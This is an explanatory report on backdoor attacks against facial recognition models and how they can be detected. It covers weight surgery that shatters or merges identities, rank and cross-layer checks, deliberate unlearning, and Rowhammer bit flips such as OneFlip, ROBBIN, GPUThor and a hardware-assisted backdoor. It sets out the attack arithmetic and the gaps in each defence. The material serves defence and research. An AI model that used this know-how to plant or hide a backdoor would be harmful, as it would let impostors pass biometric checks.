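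In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of several leading pretrained models lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions than the embedding itself. This makes both shattering and merging less effective, so the high success rates on FaceNet may not carry over to other models. Operators can't rely on this property for protection, however, because Bowditch and colleagues also found a way for an attacker to overcome it.

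## Detecting weight surgery in a deployed model

An operator who fears weight surgery would probably start with an accuracy test, but the test is unlikely to include the people whom the attacker has shattered or merged. It would then measure only the edit's side effects on everyone else, which can be smaller than chance variation. For example, Zehavi and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.03 percentage points after shattering one person, while chance alone moves FaceNet's score by about 0.1 points from one set of 6,000 pairs to the next. A larger test would reduce this variation, but an operator who never had the clean model would still not know what score to expect.

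Most tools for finding backdoors look for a trigger, the pattern that activates the hidden behaviour. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct this pattern, and other tools filter suspicious patterns out of incoming pictures. After weight surgery there is no pattern to find, because the target's ordinary face causes the error. Zehavi and colleagues conclude that existing defences do not seem to apply. Their conclusion is convincing for trigger searches but less so for defences that retrain the model, since retraining the last layer could restore what the edit removed.

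A file hash can show that a model has changed, but Khan and colleagues point out that it does not indicate which people the change affects.

### A missing dimension

Zehavi and colleagues propose checking the rank of the model's last matrix, which requires only the weights. Random variation in training makes it very likely that FaceNet's embeddings can vary in all 512 dimensions, which would give the matrix a rank of 512. Each projection removes one dimension, so shattering one person or merging one pair lowers the rank to 511.

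A single embedding does not show that an attacker has removed a direction. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the attacker removes the direction (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), and (1, 3) becomes (−0.8, 0.6). None of these numbers is zero, but every edited embedding is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), so they all lie on one line instead of filling the plane.

A program can find such a gap in 512 dimensions by calculating the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each of 512 perpendicular directions. A value of zero, or one so small that rounding error could explain it, indicates a missing dimension. Zehavi and colleagues found that their edit otherwise hardly changed the distribution of these values. The calculation is quick and doesn't need photographs or a clean copy of the model.

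However, they also showed that an attacker can adapt the edit to pass this test, so full rank is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

A reduced rank is not conclusive either. Developers sometimes lower the rank of a matrix to make a model smaller. Bowditch and colleagues found that several leading models' embeddings lie close to a smaller subspace, which suggests that some clean matrices could have very small singular values. An operator who counted every small value as a missing dimension might accuse an honest supplier. A single zero among ordinary values is much more suspicious.

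### Comparing the last layer with an earlier one

Weight surgery leaves the earlier layers intact, so their outputs still separate Anna from Ben after an attacker has merged the two. Khan and colleagues' check therefore compares each pair of pictures at both the last layer and the deepest non-linear layer before it. In FaceNet, the outputs of that earlier layer distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs with 99% accuracy.

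The operator first needs a small set of reference pictures. Khan and colleagues used 64 pairs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people. At both layers, they calculated each pair's cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), then fitted one bell curve to the same-person distances and another to the different-person distances. The operator runs the reference pictures through the suspect model itself, so this doesn't require a clean model.

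When a new pair arrives, the check measures its distance $d$ at each layer and reads off the heights of that layer's two curves, $p_{\text{same}}(d)$ and $p_{\text{diff}}(d)$. These give a score between 0 (clearly the same person) and 1 (clearly different people):

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{diff}}(d)}{p_{\text{same}}(d)+p_{\text{diff}}(d)}$$

The disagreement between the layers is

$$\Delta=\lvert R_{\text{last}}-R_{\text{earlier}}\rvert$$

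and the check flags the pair if $\Delta$ reaches an alarm threshold $\gamma$.

Suppose that same-person pairs have an average distance of 0.3 at both layers, and that different-person pairs average 0.6 at the earlier layer and 1.0 at the last. If every curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, some typical pairs would score as follows:

| Pair of pictures | Distance, earlier layer | Distance, last layer | $R_{\text{earlier}}$ | $R_{\text{last}}$ | $\Delta$ |
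|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers, no attack | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Anna and Ben, merged | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Two lookalikes, merged | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Anna twice, shattered | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Anna twice, shattered less completely | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.98, the check flags the ordinary merged pair and the fully shattered one but misses the other two attacked pairs.

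A lower $\gamma$ would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. The earlier layer is wrong about 1% of pairs even without an attack, and it often disagrees with the last layer on those pairs. A high $\gamma$ filters out most of these disagreements because it requires both layers to give clear results.

Khan and colleagues tested the check on FaceNet models they had attacked. They merged one pair of people in each of 1,000 models and shattered four people in each of another 1,000. To set $\gamma$, they chose an acceptable false-positive rate (the share of clean pairs that the check flags) and found the matching value using only clean pairs. An operator could do the same, but a low rate requires many pictures. At a rate of 0.000016, or 1 in 62,500, about 625,000 clean pairs would produce only ten false alarms.

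At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the check flagged 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of shattered ones. At the strictest settings, these shares fell to 88.9% and 82.1%. Shattering is harder to detect because it spreads a person's embeddings unevenly, leaving some pairs far apart and others at a distance that could fit either curve. Some missed pairs may be harmless, since the layers also agree when the edit fails to change the result.

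### Few attacks among many comparisons

These shares, known as recall, don't tell an operator how many alarms will be real. That also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons, of which ten involve a merged pair:

| False-positive rate | Recall for merging | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.6% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
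| 0.0001 | 92.5% | about 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.000016 | 88.9% | about 9 | about 16 | 36% |

The strictest setting loses less than one true alarm and avoids more than 980 false ones. A reviewer could check 25 pairs of photographs in a few minutes. If all the attacked comparisons come from one edit, the nine true alarms would involve the same two people, while the false ones would probably involve many different people.

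A passport gate makes one comparison for each traveller, so 16 false alarms would be spread over a million travellers. A single search of a gallery of 12 million people makes 12 million comparisons, so it would produce about 190 false alarms even at the strictest setting.

To detect merging, the operator can avoid most of this work by checking only the pairs that the system accepts, because a merged identity helps an impostor only if the system declares a match. To detect shattering, the operator also has to check the millions of non-matches, because the attack turns true matches into non-matches.

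The check adds little computation to each comparison, but it requires the earlier layer's output for each enrolled person as well as their embedding. The operator must either store that output at enrolment or keep the photographs and recompute it.

### Where the check may fail

Khan and colleagues tested only FaceNet. The check assumes that the model ends in a linear layer and that the attacker left the earlier layer unchanged. If an edit affects both layers, they may give the same wrong answer. The score treats same-person and different-person pairs as equally common, but at a border nearly all travellers carry their own passports. The check also became less reliable as more people were attacked in a single model, though an attacker who targets many people risks a visible loss of accuracy.

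A more serious weakness is that the check does worse when the two merged people already look similar. It easily detects a merger of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, because the earlier layer clearly separates them. But an attacker would want to merge lookalikes where a guard compares the traveller with the passport photograph, so the check is weakest in the cases that the guard is also most likely to miss.

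These results are also preliminary. Khan and colleagues presented the paper as a work in progress on 15 April 2026 at HotSoS, an online security symposium sponsored by the US National Security Agency. According to its call for papers, HotSoS requires such work to be unpublished and offers feedback to help researchers prepare it for a leading venue. No peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared yet.

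### When the operator made the change

A correct alarm doesn't prove an attack, because an operator may have a good reason to stop a model from recognising someone. For example, data-protection law may entitle a person to ask for this. Deleting the person's photographs and retraining the model would not be enough, since a good model also recognises people who were never in its training data. The operator has to alter the model so that it fails to recognise that person, which is also the aim of shattering.

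Zakharov (*Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, 2025) proposed making a model forget a person by training it to spread that person's embeddings apart. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (*Damnatio Memoriae*, 2026) compared that approach with several others, including three of their own. They trained a model on 100,000 people, then trained it further to forget 1,000 others while still recognising the original 100,000.

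In one version of Zakharov's approach, hard dispersion, the software finds the most similar other picture of the same person for each picture and pushes the two embeddings apart. Öztürk and colleagues' most thorough method, the orthonormal frame, instead gives each picture $x_i$ its own fixed target direction $U_i$, nearly perpendicular to all the others. The training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big(1-f(x_i)\cdot U_i\big)$$

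where $f(x_i)$ is the picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, and $N$ is the number of pictures to forget. Two pictures of the same person then have a similarity close to zero, like pictures of strangers.

The researchers used 80% of each person's pictures for the forgetting and kept the rest for testing. They set the match threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on a separate group of people. For people the model was meant to forget, the table shows how often it matched two pictures of the same person, and for everyone else, how often it matched a picture with that person's averaged gallery entry.

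| Genuine comparisons that matched | Original model | Hard dispersion | Orthonormal frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, pictures used for forgetting | 91.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Forgotten people, new pictures | 91.2% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Other people outside the training data | 98.8% | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| People in the training data | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |

New pictures are the more realistic test, since a camera will capture new images of a person, and the two methods differ little on them. With either method, about one comparison in nine still produced a match. That is worse than the 2.59% that remained after Zehavi and colleagues shattered one person, but they used a different model and a much looser threshold. Öztürk and colleagues' model also had to forget 1,000 people at once, which projections could not do because they would run out of dimensions.

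Accuracy for other people fell more in searches. The gallery held about 53,000 people, and the threshold let 1 in 10,000 searches for unenrolled people return a match. Among people who were outside the training data and not meant to be forgotten, the original model found 74.4%, compared with 64.9% after hard dispersion and 55.3% after the orthonormal frame. An accuracy test could easily detect losses of this size. The orthonormal frame caused smaller losses on two models with a newer design. On the larger of these, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 69.9%.

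Old gallery entries can partly undo the forgetting. When Öztürk and colleagues averaged a forgotten person's earlier pictures into one entry, 27% of new pictures matched it after the orthonormal frame was applied, up from 1% (at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000). They conclude that the operator also has to delete such entries.

Making a model forget certain people also changes how it scores everyone else. Öztürk and colleagues call this change the footprint and measure it by how far similarity scores move, on average, for same-person and different-person comparisons. The two shifts added up to 0.015 for hard dispersion and 0.10 for the orthonormal frame. Anyone who knows how the original model's scores were distributed can look for such a shift, but it doesn't show who altered the model or why. The shift can also be an improvement, since hard dispersion made scores more consistent for people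 it was not meant to forget.

The footprint would be a poor way to detect weight surgery that targets one person. In the earlier calculation, shattering Anna lowered a stranger's similarity by only 0.0006, one twenty-fifth of the footprint of hard dispersion.

To tell deliberate forgetting from an attack, the operator needs a record of who approved the change and which model version contains it. An insider could still slip a fugitive's name into a list of genuine requests, so someone other than the person who alters the model should check each request.

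Merging is harder to explain innocently, because nobody has an obvious reason to ask a system to confuse them with someone else. Forgetting can also cause some false matches. After hard dispersion, the model matched pictures of two different forgotten people in up to 1.2% of comparisons, although the threshold was set to allow only 0.01% for ordinary strangers. A successful merger makes the same two people match almost every time. An operator who finds such a pair and can rule out twins and duplicate records has good reason to suspect an attack.

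## Flipping bits of the model in memory

A hash check examines the model file on disk, but the system recognises faces with a copy of the weights that it loads into memory at startup and may use for months. An attacker who changes only that copy changes how the model behaves, while the file and its hash stay the same.

The operating system normally stops one program from writing to another's memory. Rowhammer gets around this protection by exploiting a physical weakness in memory chips. A program that reads its own part of memory very rapidly can change bits in a neighbouring part that belongs to another program.

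### How reading memory can change it

DRAM, the usual kind of working memory, holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory renews it, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and each access to a row disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. If a program accesses the same rows often enough before the next renewal, some bits in the neighbouring rows flip.

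The problem has grown as chips have become denser. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the next generation, DDR4. Manufacturers added a defence that refreshes rows early when their neighbours are accessed heavily, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that defeat it. Mutlu (2026), in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, points out that existing models of the physical mechanism still don't account for all the major observations on real chips.

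An attacker can flip only bits stored in weak memory cells, and manufacturing differences give each memory module its own pattern of these cells. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three DDR4 modules from different makers and found weak cells in 7%, 37% and 61% of the memory pages (four-kilobyte blocks). The attacker has to place the chosen bit of the model in a weak cell that flips in the right direction. This becomes much harder with each additional bit, so researchers have tried to plant backdoors with as few flips as possible.

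### What one bit can do to a weight

Models often store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent $e$ and 23 for a fraction $m$. The value is

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}}\times 2^{\,e-127}\times(1+m)$$

The number 0.75 is $1.5\times2^{-1}$, so its exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Bit that flips | New value |
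|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.75000006 |
| Second-highest bit of the fraction | 0.875 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers multiplied by a fixed scale, instead of as floating-point numbers. Flipping the highest bit changes the weight by half of the available range, so no flip can make it extremely large.

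Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, treated the choice of bits as an optimisation problem. If $b$ is the list of bits in the model's last layer and $\hat b$ is the altered list, their program looks for

$$\min_{\hat b}\;\lambda_1 L_{\text{attack}}(\hat b)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{others}}(\hat b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(b,\hat b)\le k$$

The first term is small when the attacked picture gets the wrong label, and the second is small when other pictures keep their correct labels. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between these aims, and $d$ is the number of flipped bits.

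In an 8-bit model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, an average of 7.37 flips made the model misclassify one chosen picture every time. With a trigger, 3.4 flips made it assign 95.6% of pictures to the attacker's class. But Bai and colleagues assumed that the attacker could flip any bit precisely. The version without a trigger also wouldn't help someone fool a face recognition camera at a door, because it targets one image file and a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice.

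An earlier paper, *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), demonstrated a backdoor planted by Rowhammer on real hardware. Its experiments showed that attackers have far less choice over which bits to flip than previous proposals had assumed.

### OneFlip

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of bit flips to one. Its attack, OneFlip, targets a classifier, a model that chooses from a fixed list of classes. The classifier's last layer scores each class by multiplying every feature by its weight for that class and adding up the results.

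Nearly all of these weights lie between −1 and 1. OneFlip picks one that a single bit flip will raise to between 1 and 2. Even a weight as small as 0.005 becomes 1.28 if the flip raises its exponent by 8, which multiplies the weight by 256. Li and colleagues avoid flipping the highest exponent bit because that would make the weight so large that the model visibly fails.

A program then computes a trigger that strongly activates the feature attached to that weight. In the paper's example, the trigger raises the feature from 0.1 to 10. With a weight of 1.5, the feature adds 15 to the score of the attacker's class when the trigger is present and 0.15 otherwise, so ordinary pictures mostly keep their correct labels.

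The attacker has the model's design and exact weights, about 1,000 sample pictures and a program running on the same machine as the model. They don't need the training data. Li and colleagues reproduced the flips on two desktop computers, one with 16 GB of Samsung DDR3 memory and the other with 32 GB of Hynix DDR4. They evaluated the attack on four main combinations of model and dataset:

| Pictures | Model | Accuracy before | Loss of accuracy (points) | Attack success |
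|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| Small images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

The average success rate was 99.6%, with an average accuracy loss of 0.06 points. Both the flip and the trigger were necessary. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone succeeded 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Preparation took between 24 minutes and three days, depending on the dataset.

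*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% from flipping a single bit in models with low-precision weights.

None of the OneFlip experiments used a face recognition model. The researchers' project page, *One tiny flip can open a dangerous back door in AI*, uses face recognition only as an illustration, describing a system that identifies anyone wearing certain glasses as the company's chief executive. George Mason University (2025), where the researchers work, compares a similar scenario to a *Mission: Impossible* film. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* then mentioned facial recognition failures in its headline, and ID Tech Wire's *OneFlip Attack Shows How a Single Bit Flip Can Backdoor AI* extended the warning to biometric systems in general.

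### Unwanted flips

Hammering a row can flip other weak cells as well as the intended one. Roy and colleagues measured how this affects OneFlip on their three modules. A VGG-16 classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7%, and the attack succeeded 77.3%, 85.6% and 70.1% of the time. A smaller model, ResNet-20, did well on the module with the fewest weak cells, but its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.2% on the worst module.

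The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. Roy and colleagues gave every attack the same square trigger in a corner of the picture, whereas OneFlip normally computes the trigger's shape too. They also hammered for long enough to produce many flips. But the choice of trigger can't explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. OneFlip's loss of 0.06 points is therefore better read as the effect of one perfect flip than as the loss an attacker should expect with real memory.

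ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues propose, accounts in advance for all the flips expected in a module. It succeeded about 90% of the time on every module, but ResNet-20 lost about five points of accuracy, which a routine test could detect. The trigger alone already succeeded 49% of the time on the 32-bit version of that model, so the flips account for less than half of the result.

### From fixed classes to embeddings

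OneFlip raises the score of one class. A modern face recognition system has no class for the chief executive, so the attacker would have to flip a bit in the layers that produce the embedding.

Suppose the last of these layers is a matrix $W$ that turns a list of features $a$ into the embedding $y=Wa$. If a flip changes the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $\Delta w$, the new embedding is

$$y'=y+\Delta w\,a_j\,e_i$$

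where $e_i$ is the direction in which only the embedding's $i$-th number changes. A trigger that makes $a_j$ very large pulls everyone's embedding the same way. As with an all-to-one backdoor planted through training data, this allows dodging, but it allows impersonation only if an insider has enrolled with the trigger.

Passing as the chief executive is harder. In 512 dimensions, a person's gallery entry typically has a similarity of only about 0.04 to any one $e_i$. Even the best of the 512 directions would usually reach about 0.14, so most of the similarity to that person would have to come from the trigger.

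The attack with an insider may not need the bit flip. Making $a_j$ large pulls every embedding towards column $j$ of the matrix whether or not a bit has flipped. This pull may not change a classifier's output if no single class gains enough to win, but in an embedding system it is enough for the attack. FIBA, in which an insider enrols with a printed pattern, already achieves this with an unaltered model.

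A flip would strengthen the pull. If the column holds 512 weights of about 0.04, its length is about 0.9, and raising one weight to 1.5 increases the length to about 1.75. A trigger about half as strong might then be enough. This is a rough calculation, and an experiment on a real face model would have to confirm it.

Weight surgery is poorly suited to Rowhammer because its projection changes nearly every weight in the last matrix. Even Dumford and Scheirer's random search altered about 94 weights. None of these studies has shown that a few bit flips can make a face model confuse two chosen people who wear no trigger.

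Sabotage carries over much more easily. If a bit flip makes one weight in the last layer enormous, one number can dominate every new embedding. The similarity to older gallery entries then drops to around 0.04, and the system recognises nobody. Staff at a door would notice this within minutes, but the operator of a camera that searches for a few wanted people might take much longer, because such a camera normally finds nobody.

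### Flips in graphics memory

Many systems run their models on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Lin and colleagues demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on such a processor, an NVIDIA A6000. They flipped eight bits in the parts of its memory they tested. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. These models used 16-bit weights, and flipping the highest exponent bit of such a weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536.

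This attack sabotaged the model rather than planting a backdoor in it. The attacker had to share the graphics processor with the victim, as customers of a cloud service sometimes do, and error correction had to be off. NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn it on (The Hacker News, 2025).

A year later, University of Toronto researchers got past that defence with an attack called GPUThor. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the attack worked on the same type of processor and gave them root access, meaning full control of the host computer. A Korean news report, 송's *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개* (2026), adds that they cut the time to gain root access from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. Kaspersky's *GPUThor* (2026) is more cautious and says the attack can bypass error correction "in theory".

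An attacker with root access can simply edit the gallery, so a carefully chosen flip in the model would usually be unnecessary.

### A backdoor shared between model and chip

A dishonest chip maker can build part of a backdoor into the hardware instead of flipping bits in someone else's memory. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between the model and the chip. They alter up to three of the model's neurons so that they give unusually high values when a trigger is present, but the model itself still chooses the correct class. A small circuit in the chip monitors those neurons and, when their values are high, raises the score of the attacker's class.

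Amgain and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of everyday images, but not on faces. On the altered hardware, the model assigned every picture with the trigger to the attacker's class, compared with at most 0.6% on ordinary hardware. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Someone who tested only the model file would therefore find almost no sign of the attack.

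The circuit added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use, according to estimates from chip-design software. Amgain and colleagues call it undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests, which they consider impractical. Their attack targets custom chips for small devices, not general-purpose graphics processors. Such a chip is more likely to be in a door camera than in a large police search system.

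An embedding system has no class score for the circuit to raise. The circuit could instead push the embedding towards a stored direction, which might require a larger circuit, or force the answer "match" if the chip also does the comparison. Either attack could admit an impostor without an insider at enrolment, but Amgain and colleagues tested neither.

### What an attacker needs

A Rowhammer backdoor in a face recognition system requires four things at once:

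- **A program on the same machine.** Cloud customers may share hardware with the victim. A door controller that runs nothing else offers no such opening unless the attacker breaks into it.
- **Susceptible memory.** The right bit has to sit on a cell that flips in the right direction, ideally without damaging other weights.
- **Knowledge of the weights.** This is easy if the operator uses a public model. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *Tossing in the Dark*, study attackers with only partial knowledge, who generally have to flip several bits.
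- **A trigger at the camera.** OneFlip's triggers are computed patterns that software adds to image files. Li and colleagues didn't print them or show them to a camera, where lighting and angle would weaken them.

Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may find it difficult to share a machine with the victim.

### Protecting the weights while they run

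Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each group of data bits, commonly 8 for every 64. This common design corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two, but can miss three or more. The eight flips that Lin and colleagues found were all in different rows, so this design would have corrected them. GPUThor shows that error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended for a year, is not a complete defence (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*).

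Error correction leaves some risk, according to a rough calculation. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.05% of memory cells are weak. If weak cells were spread at random, about one group in 140,000 would contain at least three. An 8 GB module has about a billion groups, so several thousand could have errors that the memory might miss. One of the three flips would still have to hit the bit the attacker wants. Error correction therefore makes a precise backdoor much harder to plant but can't rule it out. It also takes up some memory and can slow down a graphics processor.

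Running the model on a machine that no other customer uses is a stronger defence against outsiders, because Rowhammer works only between neighbouring rows of the same physical memory. Software that only keeps customers' data apart doesn't prevent the physical disturbance. A dedicated machine costs more, and it doesn't help if the attacker breaks into it.

An operator who has to share a machine could keep the model away from weak memory cells. Roy and colleagues tested this on the module where 37% of pages had weak cells. ROBBIN's success rate fell from 90% to 49% for 32-bit weights and from 95% to 62% for 8-bit weights, which was no better than using the trigger alone. Accuracy on ordinary pictures recovered to 91%.

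Roy and colleagues warn that avoiding weak pages can waste a lot of memory. This should matter little for a face model, since 25 million 32-bit weights take only 100 megabytes and other programs can use the remaining pages. However, the operator needs a complete map of each module's weak cells. They also haven't tested the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

Training can also make a model more resistant. When Bai and colleagues attacked a model trained to avoid weights close to zero, they needed 51 flips instead of 7 to make it misclassify a chosen picture. However, the model's normal accuracy was six percentage points lower, which is a large loss for a defence against a rare attack.

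Retraining instead makes the attacker's copy of the weights out of date. After Li and colleagues trained their models a little further, OneFlip's average success rate fell to between 1% and 13%, even when the attacker tried neighbouring bits. Some combinations of bit and trigger still succeeded about 99% of the time or more, but an attacker without the new weights wouldn't know which ones. An operator who starts from a public model could gain some protection by retraining it privately.

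Checks during operation have to examine the weights in memory. Roy and colleagues point out that reloading the model from disk removes the flips along with all evidence of them. Regular restarts therefore limit how long an attack can last, but an operator who suspects an attack should save a copy of the memory before restarting.

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can flip a bit between two checks and that frequent checks take a lot of computing time, though they didn't measure how much. Their objection is weak for a face model. If checking 100 megabytes took a whole second, a check every minute would use less than 2% of one processor core's time. The altered weight would normally still be in memory at the next check, which would detect it, so the attacker would have less than a minute to reach the camera and get in.

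A simpler test is to regularly run a few fixed pictures through the system and compare their embeddings with saved ones. This can detect small changes that an accuracy test misses because they don't cause wrong decisions. In the matrix example, a flip shifts one number in the embedding of every picture for which $a_j$ is not zero, whether or not the picture contains the trigger. The comparison has to allow for tiny rounding differences, but a weight that jumps from 0.005 to 1.28 should cause a much larger shift.

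Testing with a fixed set of pictures wouldn't expose a chip like HAMLOCK's, which interferes only when the trigger is present. To detect it, the operator would have to save pictures from the door and run them again on another supplier's hardware. An impostor's picture would contain the trigger, so the two machines would identify the person differently.
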